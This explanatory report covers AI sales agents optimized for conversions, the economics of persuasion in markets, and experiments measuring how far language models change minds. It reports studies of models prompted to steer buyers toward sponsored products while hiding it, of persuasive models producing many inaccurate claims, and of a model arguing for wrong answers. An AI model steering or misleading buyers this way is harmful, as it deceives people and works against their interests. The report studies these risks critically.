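# What happens when many commercial conversations are optimized to sell

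## How sales conversations are optimized and how their effects add up

Many people now shop by talking to a computer program. A buyer types "I need a quiet vacuum cleaner for a small flat" into a shop's chat window, or into a general chatbot such as ChatGPT, and gets back a question, a shortlist and often a link to buy. The program is usually a large language model, a system trained on enormous amounts of text to produce text of its own. Its operator can tune it toward a result, which in commerce is normally a sale. An outcome-optimized agent is a conversational AI system that its operator has trained, prompted or selected by how often its conversations end in the result the operator wants. A shop can measure fairly easily how such an agent affects its own sales. It is much harder to measure the combined effect of very many agents working at once on the same buyers and the same household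 budgets, and no study has done so directly.

### What shops measure

A conversion occurs when a visitor takes the step the seller wants, usually a purchase, booking or sign-up. The conversion rate is the share of visitors who do so. Shops use A/B tests to find out whether a change raises that rate. Software randomly assigns each visitor to version A or version B of the site, so that apart from chance the two groups differ only in what they see. Suppose 50,000 people see each version, and 1,500 buy under A (3.0%) and 1,650 under B (3.3%). The lift, meaning the increase over a randomized group that did not get the change, is 0.3 percentage points, or 10% of the starting rate. The standard error of the difference is about 0.11 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

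*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a test of this kind on Javo, a sales agent that the author's own company sells. Software randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors across 100 websites to get no agent, Javo, or a general-purpose model in an identical chat window. The main comparison counts everyone assigned to a group, including people who never opened the chat. This matters because people who open a chat are often already closer to buying.

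Most published figures lack such a control group. Amazon reports that customers who use its assistant, Rufus, are over 60% more likely to buy on that shopping trip, but the same gap would also appear if Rufus had no effect and serious shoppers asked more questions. Amazon has also credited Rufus with over $10 billion a year in "incremental" sales, but according to ChannelX's *Amazon Rufus on track for $10 billion in sales* (2025), the figure rests on seven-day attribution. Such rules credit a tool with purchases people make in the days after using it, including some they would have made anyway.

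### Prompting, selecting and training

The simplest way to optimize an agent is to tell it what to do. An operator writes a prompt, which is a set of instructions the model receives before every conversation. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) used only prompts to make five leading models promote particular books. The prompts told the models to nudge people toward titles that the researchers had randomly marked as sponsored, and one version also told them to hide the attempt. In *ChatGPT Can't Sell*, Tannenbaum (2026) gave a small model the same product facts and changed only its role in the prompt. The model proposed a concrete next step in five of five scenarios as a sales representative and in two of five as a general assistant. It picked the clearly right product in three of five scenarios in both roles. Five scenarios are far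 too few to estimate an effect, but they illustrate how little an operator has to change.

An operator can also run several versions and keep whichever sells best. Web shops have long done this with page designs, and social media feeds do something similar called engagement optimization, which means ranking or designing content to maximize clicks, viewing time, replies or return visits. *A Reinforcement-Learning-Enhanced LLM Framework for Automated A/B Testing in Personalized Marketing* (Feng and Dai, 2025) describes a system that automates the whole cycle. A language model writes the variants, and an algorithm assigns them to users in real time based on profile and context, then uses click and conversion rates to adjust later assignments. The winning version can work in a way that nobody intended or even knows about. The procedure doesn't distinguish between a variant that sells more because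 it explains the product better and one that sells more because it exaggerates a shortage.

Training goes further and changes the model itself. Tannenbaum started Javo from an open model and a collection of 4.6 million commercial conversations. The model first learned to reproduce each seller reply given the conversation so far. Tannenbaum then trained it on 190,000 pairs of seller replies taken from similar moments in different conversations. In each pair, one reply had preceded progress (a stated intention to buy, a booking, or a sales lead) and the other had preceded a stall or an exit. Training made replies of the first kind more likely. The labels did not account for whether the buyer was glad a month later. An outcome-only reward scores a model on the result it obtains, not on how it obtains it. Javo's training was not purely outcome-only, because Tannenbaum also included 34,000 examples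 that teach the model not to invent discounts, not to make claims absent from the catalog, and to answer honestly when a customer asks whether it is an AI.

Such training can also run continuously. *SalesLoop* (2026) describes a system that its developers updated every month on the previous month's conversions, during a 160-day live test with 16.5 million sales leads. That system ranks leads and does not talk to buyers, but a shop could update a sales agent in the same way. A shop could also combine these methods. Javo, for instance, still receives a prompt listing each site's allowed offers and tone.

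### Information, persuasion, steering and manipulation

The buyer from earlier wants a quiet vacuum cleaner, and the shop stocks a quiet model at $120 and a louder one at $180 that earns it more. An agent that states each model's noise level is giving information. If it adds that someone who works nights will probably care more about noise than suction, it is trying to persuade by offering a reason the buyer can weigh. Steering is moving a buyer toward an option because it pays the seller or platform more, whether or not it suits the buyer. The agent would be steering if it promoted the $180 model for its margin, even if everything it said was true. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses, such as saying "only two left" when the warehouse is full or appealing to a new parent's fear of dust. A dark pattern is a design that gets users to do what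 they did not intend or would not choose if well informed, such as a cancellation link that few people can find.

Steering concerns the seller's reason for favoring an option, and manipulation concerns the means of influence, so an agent can do either without the other. Sales statistics count a purchase the same way whether it followed steering, manipulation, or both. *ChatGPT Can't Sell* points out that a fair comparison of two laptops may be excellent advice and fail every sales metric, while a recommendation that maximizes conversion may raise orders and mislead the buyer.

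Returns and complaints reveal some of the damage, but they will miss most steering, because a buyer who never hears of the quieter, cheaper model doesn't know to complain. In the book experiment, Salvi and colleagues found that instructions to persuade changed which titles people picked, but found no significant difference in the share who kept their book when offered a dollar instead. A seller watching only completed sales would have noticed nothing odd. Detecting steering requires a paired test, an audit that compares the agent's advice when only one thing changes, such as the commission paid.

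### How far this had spread by late 2026

Amazon runs one of the largest shopping assistants. Modern Retail (2026) reported that Rufus had 300 million users in 2025. Alexa for Shopping replaced Rufus in May 2026 (Customer Experience Dive, 2026). *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by the end of October, more than 400 million people had used Amazon's assistant within a year. These counts don't show how Amazon tunes the assistant, so they can't establish whether it is outcome-optimized in the strict sense.

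Smaller sellers buy their agents from vendors. The sites in Javo's trial included those of fragrance brands, island resorts and wealth advisers. IPA's *The AI platform updates agencies need on their radar* notes that Meta now offers companies a "Business Agent" to deal with customers. Salesforce, a software company, said in a release carried in The Agile Brand Guide's *The First Agentic Holiday Season* (2026) that brands with shopping agents grew their sales 69% faster than traditional retailers over Cyber Week, the days around Black Friday. The agents may not explain the difference, since brands that were already growing fast may be more likely to buy new software.

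Advertising inside general chatbots has grown very quickly. OpenAI launched ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, and by August 31 they were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports that the number of advertisers rose from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000 in October. Ads are now available in 89 countries, and more than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

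So far, OpenAI mostly optimizes the ad beside the conversation. Its system interprets what a user wants across several turns of a chat and then runs an auction among advertisers, according to Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026). Since August, advertisers have been able to buy campaigns that aim for the clicks most likely to convert, according to AdNews' *OpenAI upgrades ChatGPT Ads* (2026). OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* states that ads are labeled, appear separately from the answer and do not influence it. A newer format moves the selling into the conversation. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*, from September, announced a test of Sponsored Agents, in which clicking an ad opens a chat with an agent that a business sponsors.

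How many purchases involve AI depends heavily on what one counts. Manic (2026), in *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday*, reports that over half of shoppers used AI to choose what to buy, while the Salesforce release reports that one in five started their Cyber Week shopping with it. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that on Cyber Monday, November 30, visits to US shops through links from AI services were up 91% from the year before. Those visits ended in a purchase 72% more often than other visits, compared with 17% more often a year earlier. This again compares different people, not the same people with and without AI.

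Buyer's agents, meaning software that searches, compares, negotiates or buys on the consumer's behalf, still rarely completed purchases. By Manic's figures, AI agents placed only about one in 6,150 Black Friday orders. For now, AI mostly influences what people choose, and they still pay for it themselves.

### Why single-shop gains do not sum

A careful trial might find that the agent raises one shop's sales by 10%, about the size of the gain in revenue per visitor that Tannenbaum reports for Javo. Total sales would not necessarily rise by 10% if every shop installed the agent, because the trial counts sales at only one shop and can't show where the extra ones came from. Some buyers would otherwise have spent nothing, while others would have bought something similar from a rival. Economists call this second part of the gain business stealing, and it cancels out across the market.

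Suppose ten shops each sell 100 units, 1,000 in all. If one shop adopts the agent, it gains 10 units, of which 8 come from its nine rivals (about 0.9 from each) and 2 from new spending. If all ten adopt it, each gains 10 units and loses about 0.9 to each rival, or 8 in total. Each shop then sells 102 units, and the market grows to 1,020. Adding up the gains from ten separate trials would put the market at 1,100, implying growth of 100 units, five times the actual 20.

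| Shops with the agent | Sales of each shop with it | Sales of each shop without it | Whole market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 110 | 99.1 | 1,002 |
| 5 | 106.4 | 95.6 | 1,010 |
| 9 | 102.9 | 92 | 1,018 |
| 10 | 102 | – | 1,020 |

The last shop without the agent has fallen to 92, and adopting it brings the shop up to 102. Its A/B test would therefore show a gain of nearly 11%, about as large as the early adopters' gains, even though the market has grown by only 2%. A shop that then dropped the agent would fall back to 92. Each shop therefore has a good reason to adopt the agent and keep it, even if the agents cost the ten shops more than the extra sales bring in.

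The split of 8 and 2 is invented, and the real one could lie almost anywhere. Nearly all of the gain may come from rivals when buyers were going to get a new refrigerator anyway, but much of it may be new when an agent talks people into a second holiday. Even the money for new sales may come from savings, another kind of purchase, or next month's purchase of the same thing. The arithmetic also assumes that agents work equally well however many there are, but buyers who meet one in every shop might grow tired of them or get better at using them.

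### What the sum leaves out

Even a correct total of sales across the market is a poor measure of how buyers fare. Consumer surplus, which is what a purchase is worth to the buyer minus the price paid, is a better one. Someone who pays $50 for a coat worth $60 to them is $10 better off. If an agent talks the same person into a $75 coat that is worth $65 to them, they are $10 worse off than if they had bought nothing. The shop records one conversion in both cases, and more revenue in the second. Zac and Gal found something similar in a laboratory experiment with 265 people, where shoppers who used chatbots spent more but did not end up with better-rated products.

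Prices can also change. An A/B test doesn't capture this because both groups see the same prices, but shops may later charge more if they find that buyers are less inclined to compare, or to cover the cost of agents and advertising. The effect on shoppers' time is unclear. Adobe found that visitors arriving from AI services spent 94% longer on shops' sites than other visitors did, which could mean that they chose carefully or that they wasted time. Some purchases also leave buyers in debt. Americans put a record $1.10 billion of Cyber Monday spending on buy-now-pay-later plans, though nobody knows how much of it followed an AI's advice.

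Lost trust in advice is probably the hardest effect to measure, because it is spread across sellers. A buyer who catches one agent lying may not believe the next one, even if it is honest. The shop that lied bears only part of this harm, and its A/B test won't show much of it, because buyers in both groups are equally suspicious.

### Three rival expectations

Optimists expect agents mainly to remove friction. Many people leave a shop without buying because they could not find the right product or get a simple answer, and an agent that sells more by fixing this helps both buyer and seller. Salvi and colleagues, whose experiment is about the dangers, acknowledge that dialogue could help people put vague preferences into words, navigate large catalogs and think through trade-offs. If the optimists are right, gains should be largest where buyers know least, product returns should not rise, and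 buyers should still be satisfied with their purchases after learning how the agent works. Much of the gain should also remain when every shop has an agent, because a shop can match buyers to products better without taking sales from rivals.

A more pessimistic view is that competition for sales rewards manipulation, even when no one has bad intentions. Selection and training favor whatever produces sales, and manipulation sometimes does, so a shop that forbids it risks ending up like the holdout with 92 units. Salvi and colleagues point out that companies now selling ads in chatbots had earlier called the idea a "last resort", which is consistent with commercial pressure wearing down restraint. If this view is right, models optimized for sales will become less truthful unless someone trains against it, buyers will mostly fail to notice that they are being steered, and the worst practices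 will spread until a regulator steps in.

Others accept that the temptation exists but expect competition, reputation and buyers' own software to contain it. Shops depend on repeat customers and lose money on returns. People who suspect a chatbot of putting sellers' interests ahead of theirs can switch to another, which gives OpenAI a business reason to keep its promise about independent answers. A buyer's agent that reads every specification and never tires should also be hard to rush with a false countdown. This view depends on sellers letting buyers' agents use their sites, and the early signs are mixed. Amazon has blocked Meta's agent, Muse, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, calls outside shopping agents "still not great, nor more convenient", Constantin reports. It also depends on who pays for the buyer's agent, since one funded by advertising has to serve advertisers as well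 as the buyer.

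## Economic models of persuasion in markets

Economists have debated for over a century whether selling helps or harms buyers, usually with advertising as their example. Much of this work also applies to sales agents, because the models often specify only how much persuasion raises what people will pay, not how it does so. Dai and Koh (2024), in *Flexible Demand Manipulation*, explicitly count conversations with AI systems as a form of advertising. A model like theirs helps identify the conditions under which sales agents would leave buyers better or worse off, but it can't be used to measure the size of real effects.

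### Why people respond to advertising

In *The Economic Analysis of Advertising*, Bagwell (2003) groups the literature by its explanation of why people respond to advertising. On the informative view, they respond because advertisements save them some of the effort of learning what products exist, what they cost and how good they are. Buyers then compare more, new firms can make themselves known, and prices tend to fall.

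On the persuasive view, advertising changes what people want and makes similar products seem different. Buyers become attached to a brand and less sensitive to its price, so prices tend to rise and new firms find it harder to enter the market. On the complementary view, tastes stay the same, but advertising makes the product worth more to its owner. For example, a watch may bring more prestige because other people have seen the ads.

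A single chat about vacuum cleaners could involve all of this. Bagwell concludes from the evidence that no single view holds in every setting, so it probably isn't worth asking whether AI selling in general is informative or persuasive.

The views differ most when the agent has changed the buyer's mind. In the earlier example, a person pays $75 for a coat that was worth $65 to them. If the agent's praise had raised that value to $80 by the time they paid, they are $5 better off by their new tastes and $10 worse off by their old ones. If the agent told them truthfully that the coat is waterproof, the new valuation is simply better informed. If it flattered them and the effect wore off within a week, the old valuation seems the better measure.

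Dixit and Norman (1976), in *Advertising and Welfare*, argued that for one common kind of advertising this choice doesn't matter. If a monopolist's advertising raises the price, they concluded, there is too much of it by either standard. Suppose a shop sells 100 coats, spends an extra $90 on advertising, and can then charge $1 more per coat without losing customers. The shop gains $10. But the extra $100 comes from people who were going to buy a coat anyway, so it is only a transfer, while the $90 is a real cost. For a small increase in advertising, the change in total welfare is roughly:

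change in profit − (units already sold × rise in price)

In the example this is $10 − $100 = −$90. A seller keeps adding advertising until a little more would no longer raise profit. At that point the first term is zero and the second is still subtracted, so buyers and seller together would gain if the seller advertised slightly less. Dixit and Norman found that the argument that advertising is excessive is even stronger when several firms compete.

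In a comment also titled *Advertising and Welfare*, Shapiro (1980) objected that the argument fails when there is more than one consumer. Dixit and Norman in effect assume that the coats were already going to the people who would value them most after the advertising. If an advertisement reaches someone who would love the coat but had never heard of it, the calculation misses part of the gain.

Bagwell describes a related objection from the complementary view. The 100 existing customers may enjoy their coats more because of the advertising, but Dixit and Norman leave this out because they apply the same tastes before and after it. If we count this extra enjoyment, a monopolist may advertise too little even when the price rises, and certainly does when the price stays the same or falls. The case against advertising is therefore strongest when it raises prices, tells buyers nothing useful and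 adds nothing to their enjoyment.

### Persuading each buyer separately

Dai and Koh ask what happens when a seller can persuade each person by a different amount, as an agent in a private conversation might. Their main example has a single seller, a product that costs nothing to make, and buyers who each want at most one unit. Buyers' valuations, meaning what the product is worth to them, are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The seller charges everyone the same price, and at a price of p, a share 1 − p of people buy. Raising someone's valuation from x to y costs 2(y − x)², so raising it by 0.1 costs only 0.02, while raising it by 0.5 costs 0.5.

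Without persuasion, revenue at price p is p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1/2. Half of people buy, gaining 0.25 each on average, so consumer surplus is 0.125 per person in the market.

If the seller can only raise everyone's valuation by the same amount d, much as a television campaign would, the best price becomes (1 + d)/2. Profit is (1 + d)²/4 − 2d², which peaks at d = 1/7, and the price rises to 4/7. People with original valuations between 3/7 and 4/7 now pay more than the product was worth to them, and those with higher valuations pay more than before. Measured at original valuations, consumer surplus falls to 0.082.

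A seller that can target each buyer spends nothing on people who would buy anyway. It sets a price p and raises the valuations of people just below p to exactly p. It then persuades people with lower and lower valuations until persuading one more person costs as much as the sale brings in, which happens at the original valuation x where 2(p − x)² = p. The most profitable price is about 0.82, and at that price the seller persuades everyone whose original valuation is between about 0.18 and 0.82.

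At a price of 0.82, only 18% of people would have bought without persuasion, and they gain 0.09 each on average. Another 64% buy because the seller persuaded them, and they lose 0.32 each on average. Consumer surplus is therefore −0.189, so buyers as a group would be better off if the product did not exist. Normally, a seller that raises its price loses the customers who value the product least, which keeps the price down. Here the seller can persuade those customers to buy anyway, so it has much less reason to avoid raising its price.

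| | Price | Share who buy | Seller's profit | Consumer surplus at original valuations | Consumer surplus at final valuations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persuasion | 0.50 | 50% | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Same persuasion for everyone | 0.57 | 57% | 0.286 | 0.082 | 0.163 |
| Targeted, to serve the seller | 0.82 | 82% | 0.498 | −0.189 | 0.016 |
| Targeted, to serve buyers | 0.27 | 94% | 0.250 | 0.248 | 0.269 |

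The final column counts the whole rise in valuations as a gain from persuasion, which is more generous than Dixit and Norman's method. Whether buyers gain or lose from the television campaign depends on which tastes are used to measure their welfare. When persuasion targets each buyer on the seller's behalf, buyers lose under either set of tastes, because the seller captures nearly all of the added value through the price.

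How much buyers lose depends heavily on the cost of persuasion. If persuasion cost four times as much, the same formulas would give a targeted price of 0.64 and a consumer surplus of about 0.02, measured at buyers' original valuations. If it cost half as much, the seller would persuade everyone to pay a price of 1, and buyers would lose an average of 0.5 each.

The last row of the table shows that the same technology can lower the price. Suppose a platform uses persuasion to benefit buyers, while the seller still sets the price. The seller can always earn 0.25 by charging 0.50, so it will accept a lower price only if enough extra people buy. At 0.27, it must sell to 94% of people. The platform therefore persuades people with valuations just below 0.27 to buy at that price. It doesn't raise their valuations further because the seller would then charge more. Consumer surplus nearly doubles,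 although about a fifth of people now buy at an average loss of 0.10 so that everyone else can pay less. Persuasion also costs the platform about 0.006 per person.

Dai and Koh show that a platform serving buyers' original interests would not persuade them if it could also control what they learn about how well the product suits them. It would give them some information instead. A seller in the example would tell people nothing about fit, so that everyone expects the average value of 0.5. It would then persuade them all that the product is worth 0.75 and sell to everyone at that price. Its profit would be 0.625, higher than in any row of the table, and buyers would lose 0.25 each on average. An agent that serves the seller may therefore have as much reason to withhold information about who a product suits as to praise it.

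A ban on targeting would bring the market back to the second row of the table. Buyers would be much better off than in the third row but, measured by their original valuations, still worse off than with no persuasion. Dai and Koh find that a regulator could do better by limiting whom the seller may target and how far it may raise their valuations. But the regulator would need to know a great deal about individual buyers to set those limits.

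### When buyers find out

In *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2023) study buyers who learn from experience, unlike Dai and Koh's, who never do. A platform offers a buyer one of several products at a time and sets the price. Each product is either good, worth 1, or bad, worth 0, and the buyer can't tell which in advance. Only a bad product ever gives its owner an unpleasant surprise. It eventually will, but not while it is "glossy".

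Glossiness is anything that hides a bad product's faults for a while, such as attractive packaging or delayed costs. It wears off at random at a rate ρ, so it lasts 1/ρ on average. The longer a buyer uses a product without a bad surprise, the more confident they become that it is good. The platform always charges the most the buyer is willing to pay, which equals the buyer's estimate of the probability that the product is good. The price therefore rises as the buyer becomes more confident.

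Suppose a buyer thinks that a product has a 50% chance of being good, and that half of bad products start out glossy. The first price is then 0.50. If the platform knows no more than the buyer, the buyer gets 0.50 of value on average and breaks even. Now suppose the platform can tell from data on similar customers which products are glossy. Only bad products are glossy in this model, so two-thirds of the rest are good. The buyer still pays 0.50, but gets 0.67 of value on average if the platform guides them to a non-glossy product and nothing if it guides them to a glossy one.

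The platform's choice between these depends on how fast the gloss fades. If it fades quickly, the buyer soon discovers the fault and stops paying, so the platform earns more by avoiding glossy products. Its knowledge then helps the buyer, even though it cares only about profit. If the gloss lasts, the buyer has no bad surprise for a long time, grows more confident, and pays a rising price for a bad product. The platform then prefers glossy products, and its knowledge harms the buyer. Acemoglu and colleagues prove the first result for sufficiently fast fading and the second for sufficiently slow fading. Better data raises the platform's profits in both cases, so higher profits are not evidence of which case applies.

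More choice normally helps buyers, but it can hurt them here. With the numbers above, each product has a 25% chance of being glossy. The chance that at least one is glossy is 44% with two products and 94% with ten, so a platform with a large catalog will nearly always find a glossy product the buyer is willing to try. Acemoglu and colleagues show that each added product hurts buyers if gloss lasts long enough, there are already enough products, and buyers start with similar opinions of all of them. Makhdoumi adds in *How AI Could Potentially Manipulate Consumers* (Fuqua School of Business) that once a buyer sees through one product's gloss, the platform will switch to another.

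All of this depends on buyers not realizing how much the platform knows. They learn sensibly from using a product but infer nothing from the platform's choice to offer it. If they did draw inferences from that choice, the harm could disappear. Acemoglu and colleagues note that buyers might treat a recommendation of anything but the product they already thought best as a sign of manipulation, and the platform then couldn't use its data. It also couldn't help buyers, because they would reject good recommendations along with bad ones. One dishonest agent harms honest ones through the same loss of trust.

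### Competition that doesn't protect buyers

Dai and Koh study one seller, and Acemoglu and colleagues study one platform. Competition between sellers may not solve the problem, and it can make selling more intense. Suppose two similar shops each earn a profit of 10. A sales agent costs 2 and takes 4 in profit from a rival that has no agent. If both shops have an agent, neither takes profit from the other, and each earns 8.

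| | Shop B has no agent | Shop B has an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Shop A has no agent | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 6, B earns 12 |
| Shop A has an agent | A earns 12, B earns 6 | A earns 8, B earns 8 |

Whatever B does, A earns 2 more with an agent, and the same is true for B. Both therefore get one and earn 8 each, although each would earn 10 if neither had one. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, where each side's best choice leaves both worse off. It arises when an agent costs less than the seller earns from all the sales it brings in, but more than the seller earns from the ones that aren't taken from rivals. In the earlier example with ten shops, this happens when an agent costs more than a shop earns on 2 extra units but less than it earns on 10.

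A dilemma for sellers can be good for buyers. Sellers would earn more if none of them ever cut prices, but buyers benefit when they do. Buyers may also gain at sellers' expense if the agents compete by giving better information, but both may lose if the agents compete by exaggerating.

Cigarette advertising in the United States fits the pattern fairly well. *The Effect Of The 1971 Advertising Ban On Behavior* (1999) reports that advertising had no significant effect on total demand for cigarettes before or after the 1971 ban on television and radio advertising, but that it did stimulate competition in the industry before the ban. This is what one would expect if companies were mostly competing for existing smokers. Their spending fell sharply after the ban, which might have saved them money, but according to *The impact of advertising regulation on industry*, it passed its old level within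 five years. A rule that restricts persuasion in one channel may just move it to another.

Gabaix and Laibson explain in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* why an honest firm may not profit from exposing a dishonest rival. In their example, Hilton spends $100 to provide a hotel room. Guests also spend $20 on extras such as parking and phone calls, which cost Hilton nothing and which guests don't think about when they book. Competition drives Hilton's total revenue down to its costs, so it advertises the room at $80.

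A rival hotel called Transparent charges $100 with free extras and warns everyone about Hilton's fees. Guests who hear the warning can avoid Hilton's extras, for instance by taking a taxi instead of renting a car that needs parking. If this causes them $10 worth of trouble, Hilton's $80 room costs them $90 in all, still less than Transparent's $100. They stay with Hilton, and Transparent gains nothing from the warning. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing." A customer who understands the fees is less profitable to every hotel, so no hotel has an incentive to educate customers.

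Hidden fees persist if enough guests overlook them. A hotel can charge $20 for extras and sell them only to inattentive guests, who didn't plan ahead, or charge $10 and sell them to everyone. Hiding the higher price is more profitable if more than half of guests are inattentive. In general, their share has to exceed the dollar value of the effort needed to avoid the extras divided by the highest price the hotel can charge for them. If 60% of guests are inattentive, competition brings the room price to $88. Inattentive guests then pay $108, while attentive guests pay $88 and spend effort worth $10 to avoid the extras. That effort is wasted, since the extras cost nothing to supply, and the waste averages $4 per guest. Attentive guests also benefit from the fees that inattentive guests pay, so they have little reason to want the fees gone.

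The threshold depends on how easy the extras are to avoid. If avoiding them took only $2 worth of trouble, hotels would hide the fee even if just over 10% of guests overlooked it. An assistant that makes fees easy to avoid therefore protects the people who use it, but may leave hidden fees in place for everyone else. If it also leads nearly everyone to notice the fees, hotels stop hiding them.

Gabaix and Laibson cite evidence that customers learn to avoid bank fees, paying fewer the longer they have been with their bank. They expect each kind of hidden fee to fade as people catch on, but new customers keep arriving and firms keep inventing new fees. An agent that tests thousands of sales pitches could help firms invent them faster.

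### Repeat customers and reputation

The best reason to expect restraint is that many sellers want their customers back. Bagwell sets out a model of this in which a firm can secretly supply a bad product at any time, but customers find out after using it and never return. Suppose the product costs $60 to make well and $40 to make badly. Cheating saves $20 once. Staying honest earns the price minus $60 on every future purchase, which is worth (price − 60)/r today, where r is the interest rate from one purchase to the next. The firm stays honest if this is at least $20, or in other words if:

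price ≥ 60 + 20r

At 5% interest a year, a product that people buy every month needs a margin of only about 8 cents. If they buy it every ten years, the interest between purchases adds up to about 63%, and the margin has to be about $12.60. The same reasoning applies to an agent that could earn an extra $20 from a misleading recommendation. Reputation should work well for coffee but much less well for mattresses. It also works less well when customers are slow to notice a fault, because the seller can keep cheating in the meantime.

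The formula implies that sellers have no reason to be honest in a market where rivals push prices all the way down to costs, because a reputation is worth protecting only if future sales earn a profit. Bagwell discusses a solution that Klein and Leffler proposed in 1981. Firms spend heavily on their brand when they enter the market, then earn the money back through a margin on each sale. If they cheat, they lose that investment. With this arrangement, new entrants keep profits in check without destroying the incentive to be honest. The threat of losing a brand investment doesn't deter a seller that has none and can reopen next week under another name.

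A brand that covers many products also has more to lose by cheating customers. If customers who feel cheated over one product stop buying the others, the firm risks all of its future business with them for one small gain. This gives a shop like Amazon a reason to be careful with its assistant. But customers have to notice the problem and blame the assistant for it, and a kettle that breaks after a year may damage only its maker's reputation.

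Repeat business may also help good products win attention. Bagwell traces the idea to Phillip Nelson, who argued in 1974 that advertising reminds people of their past experience with a product, which brings more of them back if the product was good. In later models, a first sale is worth more to a firm whose customers will come back, so that firm can afford to spend more on winning it. If so, the heaviest users of sales agents would tend to have the best products. The argument can fail if bad products are much cheaper to make, because their sellers then earn more on each sale. Richard Schmalensee showed in 1978 that the worse product may then get more advertising, although his model assumes that people respond to advertising even when it is a sign of low quality.

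Platforms need buyers as well as sellers, which may restrain them in a similar way. Dai and Koh describe a platform that people join only if they expect to gain from it. Its income is the number of visitors multiplied by what it earns on each, so earning more per visitor may not raise its income if doing so drives others away. If buyers foresaw a surplus of −0.189, anyone with a better alternative would stay away. This restraint depends on buyers judging purchases by what they are really worth to them, because people who keep feeling pleased with bad purchases will keep coming back.

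Competition between platforms helps users only if they leave a platform that treats them badly. Acemoglu and colleagues leave this question open. Makhdoumi suggests that competition could even make things worse, because people who use several platforms give each one the data it needs to exploit them.

### When each side is right

The optimistic case is strongest for things that people buy often and can judge quickly. An agent that oversells a bag of coffee gains one sale but may lose years of repeat business, so it does better by finding out what the customer likes. Even a purely selfish seller then has reason to use its knowledge of customers in ways that benefit both sides. This holds only if the seller earns enough on each sale to want the next one and customers know whom to blame for bad advice.

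The pessimistic case is strongest when a sale is worth much more than it costs to persuade someone, and when buyers find out late or never whether the product is any good. A person who takes vitamins for a year may have no way of telling whether they did anything. Acemoglu and colleagues would call this gloss that never fades. Rare purchases such as mattresses carry a similar risk even when the fault becomes obvious, because the customer's next purchase is too far away to matter much to the seller. Hidden costs worsen the problem when enough people overlook them, and competition then lowers the advertised price without making the advice more honest.

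AI could change these conditions in both directions. If language models make it cheap to persuade people one at a time, more markets will resemble the third row of Dai and Koh's table. But a buyer can also ask a different model what previous owners complained about, which shortens the time that a bad product can pass for a good one. Buyers would also benefit from learning to ask why an agent is recommending something, since the platform in Acemoglu and colleagues' model can exploit only those who don't.

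## How far language models change minds in experiments

In Dai and Koh's model, the harm to buyers depends heavily on how much it costs to change someone's mind. Most experiments on how well language models change minds concern politics, not products. They are still useful for judging commercial claims, because researchers can vary the model, the prompt and the training one at a time, which shops rarely do.

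### What makes a model persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments. Nearly 77,000 adults in the UK talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Final agreement differed by an average of 9.4 points between people whom a model tried to persuade and a control group whom no model tried to persuade.

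GPT-4o shifted people's views 41% more in conversation than with a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 shifted them 52% more. For a shop, the comparison is roughly between adding a sales agent and rewriting the product page.

Using ten times as much computing power in a model's initial training was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points in persuasiveness. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart, more than twice that gain.

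The researchers also tested eight prompts. A model told only to be as persuasive as it could moved people 8.3 points, and one told to supply facts and evidence moved them 10.6. Telling the model to appeal to the listener's moral values worked less well than telling it only to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

Many of those claims were wrong. Automated checks rated 81% of claims across all conversations as accurate, and professional fact-checkers largely agreed with the ratings on a sample. But when the newer GPT-4o was prompted to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training would move people 15.9 points. Conversations under those combinations contained 22 claims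 on average, and 30% of them, or six or seven per conversation, were inaccurate. The average conversation contained fewer than six claims, and 16% of them, or about one per conversation, were inaccurate.

The inaccuracy seems to be a by-product of making so many claims, not the reason the claims persuade. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. A seller could therefore insist on accuracy without necessarily losing sales, but it may have little commercial reason to, because listeners are bad at noticing inaccuracy. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a later study, found almost no relationship between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and listeners' sense that it had lied or made things up.

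### True and false advice

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested persuasion with a quiz. Because the questions had correct answers, the experiment could show whether persuasion left people better or worse informed, which is hard to tell with political opinions. The 888 quiz takers were randomly assigned to answer ten questions alone, while chatting with another person, or while chatting with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or a wrong one. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the answers they argued for.

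In a quiz experiment, Claude was more persuasive than human advisers, so it helped people more when it shared their goal of answering correctly and harmed them more when it didn't. Quiz takers followed Claude 88.6% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 45.7% of the time when it argued for the wrong one, compared with 85.1% and 35.4% for human advisers. People working alone got 70% of questions right. Truthful advice raised this to 82% when it came from Claude and 78% when it came from humans, while deceptive advice lowered it to 55% and 62%, respectively.

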